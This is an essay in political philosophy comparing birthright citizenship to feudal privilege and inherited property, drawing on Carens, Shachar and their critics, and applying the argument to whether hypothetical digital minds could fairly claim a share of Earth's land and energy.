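# Citizenship as feudal privilege, the birthright lottery, and the claims of digital minds

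## Birthright, moral status and digital minds

A person acquires birthright citizenship at birth, through her parents or through the place where she is born. Countries differ greatly in wealth and safety, so a newborn's citizenship does much to determine how well and how long she will live. Some political philosophers therefore regard it as an inherited advantage that needs justifying. Joseph Carens compared it with feudal rank, and Ayelet Shachar with property won in a lottery of birth. A similar question arises about digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware, such as advanced AI systems or emulated brains, and that would matter morally for their own sake. Humans now control practically all the land and energy in use on Earth, and digital minds, if they come to exist, may ask what entitles humans to these resources.

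In 2024, Nigeria had 11.6 child deaths per 100 live births and North America had 0.64, according to *The Hope Report 2026* (2026) by ONE Campaign, an advocacy group. On those figures, a child born in Nigeria that year was about eighteen times as likely to die young as one born in North America, though neither child had done anything to cause the difference.

A human and a digital mind could compete for the same energy, or for land where a power station could stand. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a hypothetical case in which the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, which they think would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. The human in this example, like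 the North American child, holds a position that came with birth, and the digital mind can ask why that should count for so much.

Whether the two complaints are alike depends on what makes an advantage morally arbitrary. A fact is morally arbitrary when it gives no good reason to treat moral equals differently, and a fact that nobody chose can still give such a reason. Nobody chooses to be diabetic, but diabetes is an excellent reason to give insulin to one person and not another. So the fact that nobody chooses to be born Nigerian, or human, is not enough to show that either is morally arbitrary. The complainants also differ because the Nigerian child exists, while the digital mind may not exist yet and may never exist.

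### Citizenship at birth

A newborn can get citizenship by descent (*ius sanguinis*, the right of blood), because a parent is a citizen, or by territory (*ius soli*, the right of soil), because the birth took place inside the country. Most states use both, according to *The Global State of Citizenship 2025* (2025), a survey of nationality laws by the Global Citizenship Observatory (GLOBALCIT), a research project at the European University Institute. Every country gives citizenship to children born abroad to its citizens, and more than half of countries do so without restriction. The most common restriction applies after a generation or so. In about a fifth of countries, a citizen born abroad cannot pass citizenship to a child also born abroad, or can do so only after living in the country for a time.

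Birth in the territory counts toward citizenship in 43% of countries. In most of the Americas it is enough on its own, while elsewhere it often depends on the parents' residence status or birthplace. DeSilver (2026), in *U.S.-style birthright citizenship is uncommon around the world*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, counted 33 countries that automatically give citizenship to almost anyone born there, whatever the parents' legal status. About 50 others have narrower rules. Germany and the United Kingdom, for instance, require the parents to be legal residents, and France requires a parent who was also born in France.

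These rules are politically disputed, and a US case recently reached the Supreme Court. President Trump had issued an executive order that would have limited citizenship by birthplace to the children of citizens and legal permanent residents. On 30 June 2026 the Court ruled the order invalid, holding that children born on US soil are citizens even if their parents are there temporarily or unlawfully, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*, notes that the justices were divided. They disagreed about which births count, but with or without the order, a baby's citizenship would have depended on facts about her parents or her birthplace.

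In a chapter for BBVA OpenMind, Carens argues that birthright citizenship is a political practice that needs a justification even in its most familiar case, the child of citizens who live in their own country. His justification is that the child has an interest in membership from the start. She will probably grow up in that state, and its laws will shape her education, family life and prospects. As an adult she will be entitled to a say in those laws, and she should grow up knowing it. She is also likely to identify with the community around her. Carens thinks the same reasons hold for a child whose parents are settled immigrants.

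These are good reasons for making a child a citizen of the place where she lives. They do not address why one place should offer so much more than another, or why people from the poorer place may not move to the richer one. Carens's feudal comparison concerns this inequality and the limits on movement, so one can accept it and still think birthright citizenship is proper for residents.

### What the place of birth is worth

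Child mortality is one measure of the advantage of being born in one country rather than another. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) estimates that the death rate among children under five is 57 times as high in the country with the highest rate as in the country with the lowest. Most deaths before the age of 25 have causes that medicine can prevent or treat, so geography itself explains little of this gap. On current trends, 27.3 million children under five will die before 2030. If every country had the average death rate of high-income countries, the number would be 9.9 million.

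Incomes follow a similar pattern. The economist Branko Milanovic divided each country's people into a hundred groups by household income per head and asked how much of the variation in income across all the groups he could explain without knowing anything about individual effort. *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (Milanovic 2015) found that a person's country of residence and the distribution of income within it explain more than half. His VoxEU column on the same research, *Income inequality and citizenship*, used household surveys from 118 countries, taken in or around 2008, and found that the country alone explained more than two-thirds. The lower figure is safer to rely on, though both are large.

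Milanovic calls the gain from being born in a rich country a "citizenship premium", and he regards it as a rent, income a person receives without having done anything to produce it. The premium varies with a person's place in the income distribution. For the poorest tenth, Sweden's advantage over Congo, the poorest country in the data, is larger than it is on average, while Brazil's is smaller. This is because poor Swedes' incomes are much closer to their country's mean than poor Brazilians' are.

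The surveys record where people live rather than their citizenship, and a foreign worker in Sweden earns Swedish wages without a Swedish passport. But about 97% of people live in the country where they were born, so residence is a reasonable proxy for citizenship. The data are also old, and Milanovic expected fast growth in Asia to shrink the premium, though he doubted that even a century of faster growth in poor countries would eliminate it.

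Unlike parentage, citizenship can change during a person's life, but only immigrants whom a country has already admitted can naturalise there. According to GLOBALCIT, countries require an average of seven years' residence, and one in four requires ten or more.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right. Smashing a parked car wrongs its owner but not the car. Torturing a dog does something bad to the dog, whoever owns it. The question is whether some computers could become more like the dog or the car's owner than like the car.

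The most likely candidates for digital minds differ a good deal. A brain emulation would be a program that reproduces the causal workings of a brain in enough detail to behave as the brain does. An advanced AI system might have an internal organisation nothing like a human's. Many philosophers would say that either has moral status only if it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but they add that on some accounts a mind could have moral status without consciousness, because it can pursue goals. They also cite Shelly Kagan's view that moral status comes in degrees, so that the same amount of suffering might matter more in one being than in another.

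The comparison with citizenship raises the question of whether the human claim to the Earth's resources would be an arbitrary advantage over digital minds, if some of them had moral status comparable to a human's. Carens's case begins from the equal moral worth of all human beings, so the analogy requires something like equality between humans and those digital minds. A data centre that housed no one with interests would have no more claim on the grid than a steelworks has. The analogy does not require every AI system, or any present one, to have comparable moral status.

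A super-beneficiary is a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. The ten digital minds in the energy example would be super-beneficiaries if each lived about as well as the human. A digital mind with ordinary human needs and human moral status could also have a claim to a share, and its claim would raise the question of arbitrariness without the complication of unusual efficiency.

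### Whether digital minds will exist

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) contains the fullest set of forecasts, based on a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The answers are therefore fairly relevant to the condition about moral status.

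The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The medians for particular dates were as follows.

| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants who thought digital minds were possible mostly argued that consciousness depends on how a brain functions, not what it is made of. Sceptics replied that consciousness might require living tissue. Many who accepted the possibility still gave lower forecasts because a catastrophe might happen before digital minds are developed.

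Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, and the breakdown by profession gives this worry some support. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to settle anything, but they have the least professional stake in the subject. However, Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public, in which the median respondent in both groups gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050, the same as in Caviola and Saad's sample.

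If digital minds arrive, they may multiply quickly. Assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median survey participant expected digital minds to have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Most participants doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much of that total within a decade, although the survey defined them as minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, regardless of the resources they consume.

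Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, approaches the numbers differently. Writing in late 2025 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he describes digital minds as "for now, largely hypothetical". He thinks present AI systems could have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that is not obvious. To make forecasting tractable, he sets consciousness aside and counts systems by observable traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He scores each system from 1 to 3 on each trait. Because he thinks the traits matter more in combination, for some purposes he squares the total and divides by 225, so a perfect 15 becomes 100% and a 10 becomes 44%.

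One of Shiller's estimates starts from demand, adding up likely uses such as virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. The other starts from the supply of computer chips. Together they suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. These figures count only candidates for moral status, since many systems could show all five traits and still have none. It is also unclear what should count as one mind. If a single model serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds. The choice matters a great deal in a dispute over land and energy, because under a rule of equal shares a hundred claimants would get a hundred times as much as one.

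### Three cases

Shulman and Bostrom ask how to regard the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries and, separately, how to respond if they already exist, perhaps in great numbers. This distinction is useful in thinking about any digital mind. A person might think that nobody owes it to a possible mind to create it, but that once the mind exists, it has a serious claim to the means of living.

The comparison with citizenship needs one more distinction, which this report adds, because people could decide what digital minds may own before creating any. No published work seems to apply the comparison to all the resulting cases.

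Suppose first that digital minds exist and ask for a share of the resources humans control. Then there is someone on each side of the inequality, as there is with the Nigerian child and the North American one, and we can ask whether the human advantage has a justification that the digital minds would have reason to accept.

Suppose instead that the humans alive at the time of the decision choose never to create digital minds and keep the land and energy for themselves. A merely possible mind, one that could have existed but never does, gets nothing. It is much less clear whether anyone has suffered an arbitrary disadvantage.

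Or suppose a legislature decides in 2035 that digital minds may earn wages but not own land, and a company creates the first of them in 2040 under that law. These minds can object to the rule, but it was in force before any of them existed, and the company might not have created them without it.

A mind can move between these situations. The mind that the company switches on in 2040 was merely possible in 2035, and by 2041 it exists and has demands of its own. The decision, the rules and the creation may not come in that order, either. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. If digital minds were a by-product, there might be no rules in place, because nobody would have known that there was anything to decide.

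## Carens's comparison of citizenship with feudal rank

Carens (1987), in *Aliens and Citizens*, called citizenship in a rich Western democracy "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege". He meant that people inherit it, that it greatly improves their lives, and that it is hard to defend when they think about it carefully. Carens argues for open borders. He thinks people should normally be free to leave their own country and settle in another, subject only to the rules that bind the citizens already living there, and that the case is strongest for people who want to move from poor countries to rich ones.

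Hillier-Smith (2025), in *The Egalitarian Case for Open Borders*, quotes a longer version of the comparison from Carens's book *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013). Carens compares being born a citizen of a rich European or North American state to being born into the nobility, and being born a citizen of a poor Asian or African country to being born a medieval peasant. Rich states restrict movement by law, so even a talented and hard-working person can rarely escape the disadvantage she was born with. Carens acknowledges in openDemocracy's *The case for open borders* that many citizens of rich states belong only to the lesser nobility, that a few peasants are rich, and that some peasants get into the nobility.

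Put together, the two versions give an argument with five steps.

1. All human beings have equal moral worth.
2. A person's birthplace is morally arbitrary.
3. A person's birthplace greatly affects how well her life goes.
4. Rich states use the law, and force if necessary, to stop people born in poor countries from moving to rich ones.
5. An arrangement that treats moral equals in this way needs a justification, and this one has none.

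Carens assumes the first step, and in his BBVA OpenMind chapter he says he does not expect to persuade people who reject democratic principles altogether. The gaps in child mortality and income support the third step, and the fourth describes what border guards do. Most of the dispute concerns the other two. A defender of borders can deny that birthplace is arbitrary or offer a justification that does not depend on birthplace.

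Citizenship resembles feudal rank in three ways: people inherit it, it has a large effect on their lives, and the law stops others from acquiring it. An inequality can have some of these features without the rest. A child born in a declining mining town may have much worse prospects than one born in a prosperous city in the same country, but she can move to the city when she grows up. A medieval peasant often could not legally leave. Late medieval reformers objected to these limits on movement. Carens regards the limits as crucial to maintaining feudalism, and he thinks modern border controls tie people to their birthplace almost as effectively.

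### Citizenship for residents' children

Carens objects to exclusion, not to giving babies citizenship. If anyone could join the nobility, it would hardly matter that some people were born into it. In 1987 Carens wrote that assigning citizenship by birth might be acceptable, provided people could choose differently as adults. He later defended it outright for the children of settled residents.

Cole points out in *At the borders of political theory* that only two of the thirteen chapters in Carens's 2013 book discuss open borders. The first part of the book, which includes the case for citizenship at birth, accepts for the sake of argument that states have a right to control immigration, and the second part argues that they don't.

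Dumitru (2014), in *From Birthright Citizenship to Open Borders*, doubts that the first part helps the second. She favours open borders and worries that arguing about who deserves citizenship strengthens the belief that national distinctions matter. She draws a comparison with Homer Plessy, a man of one-eighth African descent who sat in a whites-only railway car under American segregation. His supporters could have attacked the segregation law or argued that people like him should count as white. The second strategy might have helped Plessy, but it would have endorsed the racial distinction. Dumitru thinks people who argue that immigrants' children belong to the nation make the same mistake.

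Dumitru also questions whether newborns belong to a political community. A baby has parents and perhaps siblings, but no friends or associates. Two older children who play Lego together every day have a social tie, but nobody concludes that this makes them members of a political community. Automatic citizenship can also do harm. Some countries do not accept dual citizenship, so a child who receives one nationality at birth may lose her parents' nationality, and with it the right to inherit property or take certain jobs in their country. Dumitru would prefer to protect human rights without making them depend on citizenship.

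The Plessy comparison seems too strong. People need to be classified as white only to escape the disadvantages that a racist law has created, but people who live under a government would need a say in it even if every border were open. Carens's case for the newborn rests mainly on where the child is likely to grow up, so it doesn't depend on the child already having a social life. Dumitru's warning about lost nationality is more serious, though the remedy may be for countries to accept dual citizenship, as Carens recommends. None of Dumitru's doubts count against the feudal comparison itself, and she makes the same complaint when she asks why some children should have rights from birth that others lack.

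### A veil of ignorance for the whole world

Carens argues for open borders using three theories that disagree about much else: Robert Nozick's theory of property rights, utilitarianism, and John Rawls's theory of justice, which he discusses at greatest length. A utilitarian, for example, would count a foreigner's gains from migration as much as a citizen's losses.

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where they did not know their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. He argued that they would first guarantee everyone equal basic liberties. They would then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off and were attached to positions that everyone had a fair chance to attain. The liberties would have priority, so people could not trade them for economic gain.

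Carens extends Rawls's veil of ignorance from a single society with no migration to the whole world. The veil is meant to stop people from favouring principles that suit their own circumstances, and he thinks being a citizen of a rich or poor country is one such circumstance. Migration and trade also cross borders, and a state that uses force against foreigners owes them a justification. So the people choosing principles should not know which country they come from.

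People behind the veil judge a restriction from the position of whoever would lose most by it. For immigration controls, that is the person who wants to enter. She may want a better job, have fallen in love with a foreigner, or belong to a religion with few followers in her own country. Most people would never use a right to migrate, just as many never use their religious freedom, but Carens thinks people behind the veil would insist on both because either could turn out to be essential to their plans.

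Carens also objects to borders because they restrict an important freedom. This objection does not require a large gap between rich and poor countries, since Carens thinks people would want freedom to migrate even in a just world, where international inequality would be much smaller. It would therefore remain if the feudal comparison failed.

Lenard (2014), in *The Ethics of Immigration symposium*, explains that Carens thinks people have the same interest in moving freely between countries as within one, and that Carens finds it puzzling that international law treats only movement within a country as a human right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010) gives David Miller's reply that a person needs only enough freedom of movement to find an adequate range of work and relationships. Kieran Oberman answers that people have an interest in the full range of options, which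 is why they should be free to move within a country. Even if Miller is right, his reply works best against the claim of a Swede who would like to live in Canada. It is weaker against the claim of someone whose own country offers very little, whom Carens compares to a peasant.

Carens allows one major exception. All liberties depend on public order, so people behind the veil would agree to limit immigration if unlimited immigration would cause order to collapse, even though they might turn out to be among those refused entry. A state would need evidence of the threat that everyone could accept, and a merely possible threat would not be enough. It could restrict immigration only as much as order required. In the ideal case, it could not cite the danger that its own citizens would riot against immigrants, because such riots would be unjust.

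Carens thinks that in the real world, states may also keep out invaders and people who aim to overthrow just institutions. He accepts that a country like the United States might have to limit numbers if too many people wanted to enter, and that this could exclude millions. It should then usually give priority to people whose own governments deny them basic liberties over people looking for better pay. It could not exclude anyone to protect citizens' wages or preserve the national culture, as long as immigration did not threaten liberal democratic values.

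The exception may turn out to be large, and millions of people might remain in the position of Carens's peasants. But unlike a medieval lord defending rank, the state would be giving them a reason they could have accepted before knowing where they would be born, namely that open entry would endanger everyone's freedom.

Another objection to using Rawls in this way is that his theory relies on an idea of persons as free and equal that is typical of modern democracies and that other societies may not share. Carens replies that democrats do not limit equality to people who believe in it. For instance, they treat a racist as an equal citizen even though they reject his views. Carens admits that Rawls did not intend the theory to apply worldwide.

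### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Hillier-Smith defends the second and fifth steps with what he calls the principle of moral arbitrariness, which holds that inequalities between moral equals are *pro tanto* unjust if they arise from morally arbitrary facts. *Pro tanto* means that the injustice counts against the inequality but that something else might outweigh it. The principle covers inequalities in rights, status, freedom and power as well as wealth.

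"Arbitrary" here could mean either unchosen or morally irrelevant. A baby doesn't choose her parents, but her parentage is relevant because it is a good reason for them, rather than strangers, to feed her. An adult's choice of football club is irrelevant to medical care, so a hospital would be wrong to treat one club's supporters first.

Hillier-Smith thinks irrelevance is the crucial sense, and he illustrates it with two cases from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff. In one society, doctors on duty may park where others may not, and when they turn on a flashing light, other drivers must make way. In another, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. The doctors' privileges help them save lives, while the lords' privileges rest on birth alone. Most people would object only to the second arrangement, although the inequality on the road is the same.

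Nobody chooses their birthplace, but whether it is irrelevant depends on what it is supposed to decide. Carens thinks that being born in a country to parents who live there is a good reason for a child to become a citizen of it. It is no reason for her to live longer than a child born elsewhere. So his second step should make only the more plausible claim that birthplace is irrelevant to how good a person's prospects ought to be and to whether she may move to improve them.

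Defenders of borders argue that citizens' advantages are relevant to who may enter because citizens have built their institutions through work and taxes, have special obligations to one another, and have an interest in shaping their own culture. Hillier-Smith replies that most citizens have these claims only because they were born in the country. A foreigner has paid no taxes there because the state would not let her in. He cites Phillip Cole's observation that the right to contribute is what is at stake for her.

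This is a good answer to the argument from contribution, because a state cannot fairly refuse someone the chance to contribute and then hold it against her that she has not. But Hillier-Smith also claims that the arbitrary origin of all these interests weakens them as grounds for exclusion. That does not follow, because the baby's claim on her parents also comes from a birth she did not choose, and it is no weaker for that. Special obligations between citizens might be similar. Carens denies that they justify keeping foreigners out, but their arbitrary origin does not settle that question.

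### Wellman's objections and the nobles' reply

In *Immigration and freedom of association*, Wellman (2008) defends a state's right to exclude immigrants by comparing it with an individual's right to choose whom to associate with. Hillier-Smith sets out two objections that Wellman raises against Carens.

Wellman first argues that Carens relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities resulting from unchosen circumstances are unjust. Wellman prefers relational egalitarianism, the view that justice is mainly about preventing some people from oppressing others. He thinks citizens of rich states have too little to do with citizens of poor ones for the inequality between them to be oppressive. He grants that bad luck matters somewhat, but doesn't think it matters enough to override a state's right to govern itself.

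His other objection is that if rich states have a duty to share their wealth, they could meet it by sending money instead of admitting immigrants. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give to the poor, but nobody thinks he must marry a poor person. On this view, Sweden could do its duty to people in Chad by transferring enough money, and still refuse them entry.

Hillier-Smith answers by imagining medieval nobles making the same arguments when reformers demand that they open their ranks to peasants. The nobles reply that the peasants have certainly had bad luck, but that correcting bad luck is not the proper aim of justice. They add that they have no real relationship with the peasants, whom they try to avoid. And if they do owe the peasants something, they can pay it in money and still keep them out of the nobility.

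Hillier-Smith thinks this reply is insulting as well as unconvincing. The peasants object to the nobles' power over them, and the nobles would still have that power after paying. The nobles also assume that they are entitled to decide whether to pay or to admit peasants to the nobility, when they hold that power only by birth. Bezos's right to refuse a marriage is different, because everyone has the same right over their own body and intimate relationships.

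Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who defended states' control over admission, compared states to clubs. Carens rejected the comparison in 1987, arguing that a club is private and may choose its members as it likes, while a public body must treat people equally. American states are political communities too, but few people now think California should have had the power to keep out poor people from Oklahoma during the Depression, as many Californians wanted.

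The nobles' speech is a strong but incomplete answer to the proposal to send money. Large enough transfers might give people in poor countries prospects as good as those of people in rich ones. Borders would still limit freedom and give some people power over others, but birthplace would no longer greatly affect people's lives, and the comparison with feudal rank would be much weaker. A state that keeps its borders closed without sending the money cannot use this defence.

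The speech is a weaker objection to Wellman's claim about relationships. When the nobles say they have no real relationship with the peasants, they are wrong, because they rule the peasants and live off their work. A Swede who says the same about someone in Chad may be right. The speech is therefore persuasive partly because of a fact about feudalism that may not be true of borders.

### Lords, serfs and foreigners

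A lord depended on his serfs' labour, so he stopped them from leaving. He also controlled where and how they worked and took part of what they produced. A rich state that refuses entry to a foreigner, by contrast, may want nothing from her. Without serfs, the lord would have had to work his own land, but a rich country could probably lose all contact with many of the people it excludes and remain about as rich.

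In *Transnational Capitalism and Feudal Privilege* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Michael Ball-Blakely criticizes Carens's comparison and tries to repair it. He thinks that excluding people from advantages that others have through luck is uncaring and perhaps cruel, but not clearly unjust, and even less clearly as bad as feudalism. He argues that feudalism was so unjust because lords dominated serfs in order to exploit them, and that border controls help rich countries and companies do something similar.

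Ball-Blakely takes domination to have three elements: one party has more power than the other, the weaker party cannot leave without unacceptable consequences, and nothing effectively constrains how the stronger party uses its power. He draws on Iseult Honohan, who argues that border controls contribute to domination by making it harder for people to escape an oppressive government at home, and by letting a foreign state unilaterally decide an applicant's future and enforce its decision with violence.

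Ball-Blakely adds that multinational companies can move production to whichever country offers low wages, low taxes and weak protection for workers, while the workers cannot move to a country with better conditions. Their governments need the investment and have little power to resist. If workers could leave, their governments would have to worry about losing taxpayers, and companies about losing labour. Rich states, no longer able to keep migrants out, would have a reason to stop companies from making conditions so bad that people fled.

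On this account, a worker in an export factory is fairly like a serf, since someone profits from her labour and the law helps to keep her available. How far the comparison holds depends on disputed economic questions, including whether foreign companies leave such workers worse off than they would otherwise be. The comparison also doesn't fit all poor people. A subsistence farmer in a country that attracts no foreign investment may be among the worst-off people in the world, yet no multinational company exploits her, though Honohan's two points could still apply to her.

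The difference between exclusion and exploitation would matter for digital minds too. Humans might keep them away from land and energy, as a rich state keeps out a foreigner it does not need. But humans might create them mainly for their work, and digital minds that had to work and could not leave would have a complaint much closer to a serf's.

Daniel Sharp offers a repair that does not depend on exploitation. In *Relational Equality and Immigration* (2022), he argues that immigration restrictions give citizens of rich states a troubling power over disadvantaged immigrants. According to Hillier-Smith, Sharp thinks a person has an egalitarian complaint about someone's power to withhold a good if she has a significant interest in it, the other party's refusal determines whether she can get it without a prohibitive burden, and she has no equivalent power in return. Would-be immigrants from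 poor countries often meet all three conditions. A poor country can also refuse entry to a Swede, but the Swede usually loses much less.

The condition about refusal raises a difficulty, because one state's refusal matters little if another equally good state would admit the person. Any single rich country might say that she could have gone elsewhere. But when all of them restrict entry, she may not have that alternative, so the complaint is perhaps best made against rich states as a group.

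Hillier-Smith agrees with Sharp about borders but thinks his conditions also cover cases that don't seem unjust. Bezos could transform a poor person's life by marrying her, and Oxford University could transform an applicant's life by admitting her to a unique degree course. Both have great power to refuse, and the person they refuse has no comparable power over them, yet the refusal doesn't seem unjust. Hillier-Smith therefore adds the principle of moral arbitrariness. Oxford selects students for reasons connected with its purpose, while most citizens have power over immigrants only because of where they were born.

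He treats arbitrary power and oppression as separate wrongs, either of which is enough to make a relationship *pro tanto* unjust. An employer who built up her company through her own work still wrongs her staff if she humiliates them and keeps them in unsafe conditions. Nobles who never mistreated their peasants would still have had unjust power over them. If he is right, a foreigner can have a complaint like a peasant's even if the citizens who exclude her have never profited from her work.

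This version comes closest to answering Wellman, because it finds an unequal relationship at the border itself. But it again depends on whether the citizens' power is arbitrary in the sense of being morally irrelevant. A citizen by birth did not choose her right to vote, but she has it for a good reason, which is that she lives under the laws. It is less clear whether that reason also entitles her to vote on who else may come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arash Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its border controls democratically to everyone it coerces, including the foreigners it keeps out. Miller denies that keeping people out coerces them in the relevant way. If Abizadeh is right, citizens' own principles of self-government do not give them the power to decide alone who may enter.

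## Shachar's case against inherited citizenship, and whether birth can be a lottery

Carens mainly objects to the laws that keep foreigners out. Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, is more interested in how the people inside became citizens. Nearly all of them inherited their citizenship. Shachar (2007), in *The Worth of Citizenship in an Unequal World*, puts the figure at 97 in every 100 people worldwide.

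Shachar compares citizenship with inherited property, and especially with the entail, a legal device from medieval England that kept an estate in one family and stopped anyone from selling it. Shachar and Hirschl (2007) set out the comparison in *Citizenship as Inherited Property*, and Shachar (2009) based her book *The Birthright Lottery* on it. Shachar and Hirschl think wealth and citizenship are the only important goods that still pass mainly by heredity. Philosophers have argued about inherited wealth for centuries but have seldom asked what justifies inherited citizenship.

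The law treats many intangible things as property, including patents and company shares. Shachar counts citizenship as property too, though it is an odd sort, since a citizen can't sell hers to a stranger. She borrows the term "new property" from Charles Reich, who applied it to occupational licences, welfare entitlements and other benefits that people receive from the government and rely on for their security. A Canadian citizen has a right to live in Canada and to vote there, and the state enforces these rights against people who lack them. In Shachar's terms, citizenship has a gate-keeping function, because it determines who belongs, and a wealth-preserving function, because it keeps the advantages of belonging within the group.

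### How an entail worked

Muñiz-Fraticelli (2012), in *What Justice Entails*, explains the entail with an example. George leaves land to Thomas and "the heirs of his body", meaning Thomas's direct descendants. When Thomas dies, the land goes to his daughter. She can't sell it. She can let someone else have it for the rest of her life, but when she dies it passes to Thomas's grandson, whatever she has agreed. Thomas's sister cannot inherit, and if Thomas's line dies out, the land returns to George or his descendants.

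Critics objected that entails let the dead control what the living did with their land. Adam Smith thought this absurd because he believed every generation had an equal right to the earth. Thomas Jefferson wrote the 1776 act that abolished entails in Virginia and, according to *The Stewardship Doctrine*, a study of justice between generations in American constitutional thought, counted it among his proudest achievements. Many heirs also disliked entails, because they wanted to sell the land or borrow against it. Muñiz-Fraticelli points out that English lawyers had long before invented a legal fiction to free estates from entail, and that they did so to help landholders sell, not to promote social justice.

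Shachar finds the main features of the entail in birthright citizenship. The transfer is automatic. Thomas's daughter did not have to do anything to inherit, and neither does a baby born to Canadian parents in Toronto. An immigrant who wants to become Canadian must pass official checks and swear allegiance, while the baby can leave the country, lose all connection with it and remain a citizen.

The transfer can also continue indefinitely, since each generation of citizens gains the right to pass citizenship to the next. English common law has limited perpetual control over property since at least 1682, but no similar rule applies to citizenship. Some countries stop families from passing it on after a generation or so abroad, but a family that stays at home can keep it for ever.

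People inherit citizenship by having the right parents or birthplace, and nobody else can join these heirs by needing citizenship badly or being willing to accept a citizen's duties. The heirs also pay nothing for it, although many countries tax large inheritances. The idea of charging heirs for a share of the earth is old. Another part of the same study, *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, explains that Thomas Paine proposed a "ground rent" on land, payable when the owner died. Shachar proposes a levy on inherited citizenship.

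The comparison with an entail fits citizenship by descent better than citizenship by birthplace. A baby born in Chicago to foreign tourists becomes an American even though none of her ancestors was one. An entail would work the same way only if a traveller's child born in the manor house became an heir. Shachar replies that both rules are arbitrary and that both confine citizenship to a limited pool of people. That is true, but citizenship by birthplace is still less like an entail because it admits strangers' children.

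### Rank and its transmission

Carens uses the feudal comparison to criticise a rank and the laws that stop people from leaving it. Shachar uses her comparison to criticise how people inherit that rank as well. If Sweden admitted everyone who wanted to live there, Carens would have little left to object to, because he thinks Swedish residents' children should be citizens anyway. Shachar could still ask why the child of Swedes who emigrated long ago should inherit a Swedish passport when someone who has worked in Stockholm for years may not have one.

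Shachar does not want to abolish borders, and she doubts that opening them would be enough. In a summary of the book for Rorotoko, she notes that the leading rich countries admitted about 1.75 million immigrants a year, while roughly 4.5 billion people lived in the poorer or less stable parts of the world. That is more than 2,500 people for every immigrant admitted. Most of them would stay where they were even if entry were much easier. A criticism of inherited citizenship can address their disadvantage, which a criticism of border controls cannot.

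Transmission also matters for digital minds, though Shachar does not discuss them. If a human baby and a digital mind came into existence on the same day in 2060, the baby could inherit land from her parents and, as a citizen, a share in whatever her country owns. Under present law, the digital mind could inherit neither. The baby couldn't claim to have been here first, as people alive today might, so her advantage would depend entirely on a rule about who may be an heir.

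### Does the entail explain the injustice?

Muñiz-Fraticelli, writing in a symposium on Shachar's book, thinks her comparison of citizenship to an entail explains less than she intends. He asks whether she objects to the arbitrary way people inherit citizenship or to the resulting inequality. If she objects to the method, her complaint should apply even if all countries were equally rich, and if she objects to the inequality, she should object as much to any other method that leaves people just as badly off.

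Shachar replied in the same symposium that she objects to both, but that if she had to choose she would emphasise the arbitrariness. She said her criticism would hold even if all countries were equal. This is hard to reconcile with a passage Muñiz-Fraticelli quotes from her book, in which she imagines a world without significant differences of wealth or politics between countries and concludes that "nothing is gained by tampering with the existing membership structures."

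The book's position seems better. Making children citizens of the country where their parents live becomes objectionable when it also determines who will be poor. If Sweden and Chad offered equally good lives, the rule would do little harm and would have the advantages Carens describes. Muñiz-Fraticelli adds that birthright rules help prevent statelessness and help give members of a family the same citizenship.

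He also doubts that birthright citizenship is the main source of global inequality. When American states abolished entails, rich landowners soon used trusts and other means to keep wealth in the family. He suspects that the richest citizens of the richest countries could open their citizenship to everyone and stay just as rich, as long as they kept their email contacts. Everyone inherits a citizenship from somewhere, so inequality depends on how much each citizenship is worth, not on how people acquire it.

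Shachar agrees that birthright citizenship does not cause global inequality. She calls it a conduit that passes inequality from one generation to the next, as inheritance does. She adds that the entail is a heuristic device, like the social contract, which can teach us about political authority although nobody ever signed one. Muñiz-Fraticelli shows that medieval nobles first used entails to protect their land from relatives and from the king, and were hardly thinking of the poor. Because Shachar uses the entail as a heuristic, this history does not damage her argument.

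This answers the historical point but not the one about trusts. If citizenship is only a means of passing on wealth, ending its inheritance might do little for poor people, because the wealth could be passed on another way. The natural response is to keep inherited citizenship and address how much wealth it passes on, as Shachar's levy is meant to do.

In a review of *The Birthright Lottery*, Moltchanova (2010) objects that the terms of an entail bound the heirs, whereas citizens can emigrate and can act together to change their rules of membership or even their borders, as Czechs and Slovaks did when they divided their country. Muñiz-Fraticelli similarly notes that the person who created an entail is dead, while a state still exists and may have present reasons for its rules. Responding to a related point from Duncan Ivison, another contributor to the symposium, Shachar says that property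 law changes too, and that changing either system takes collective action.
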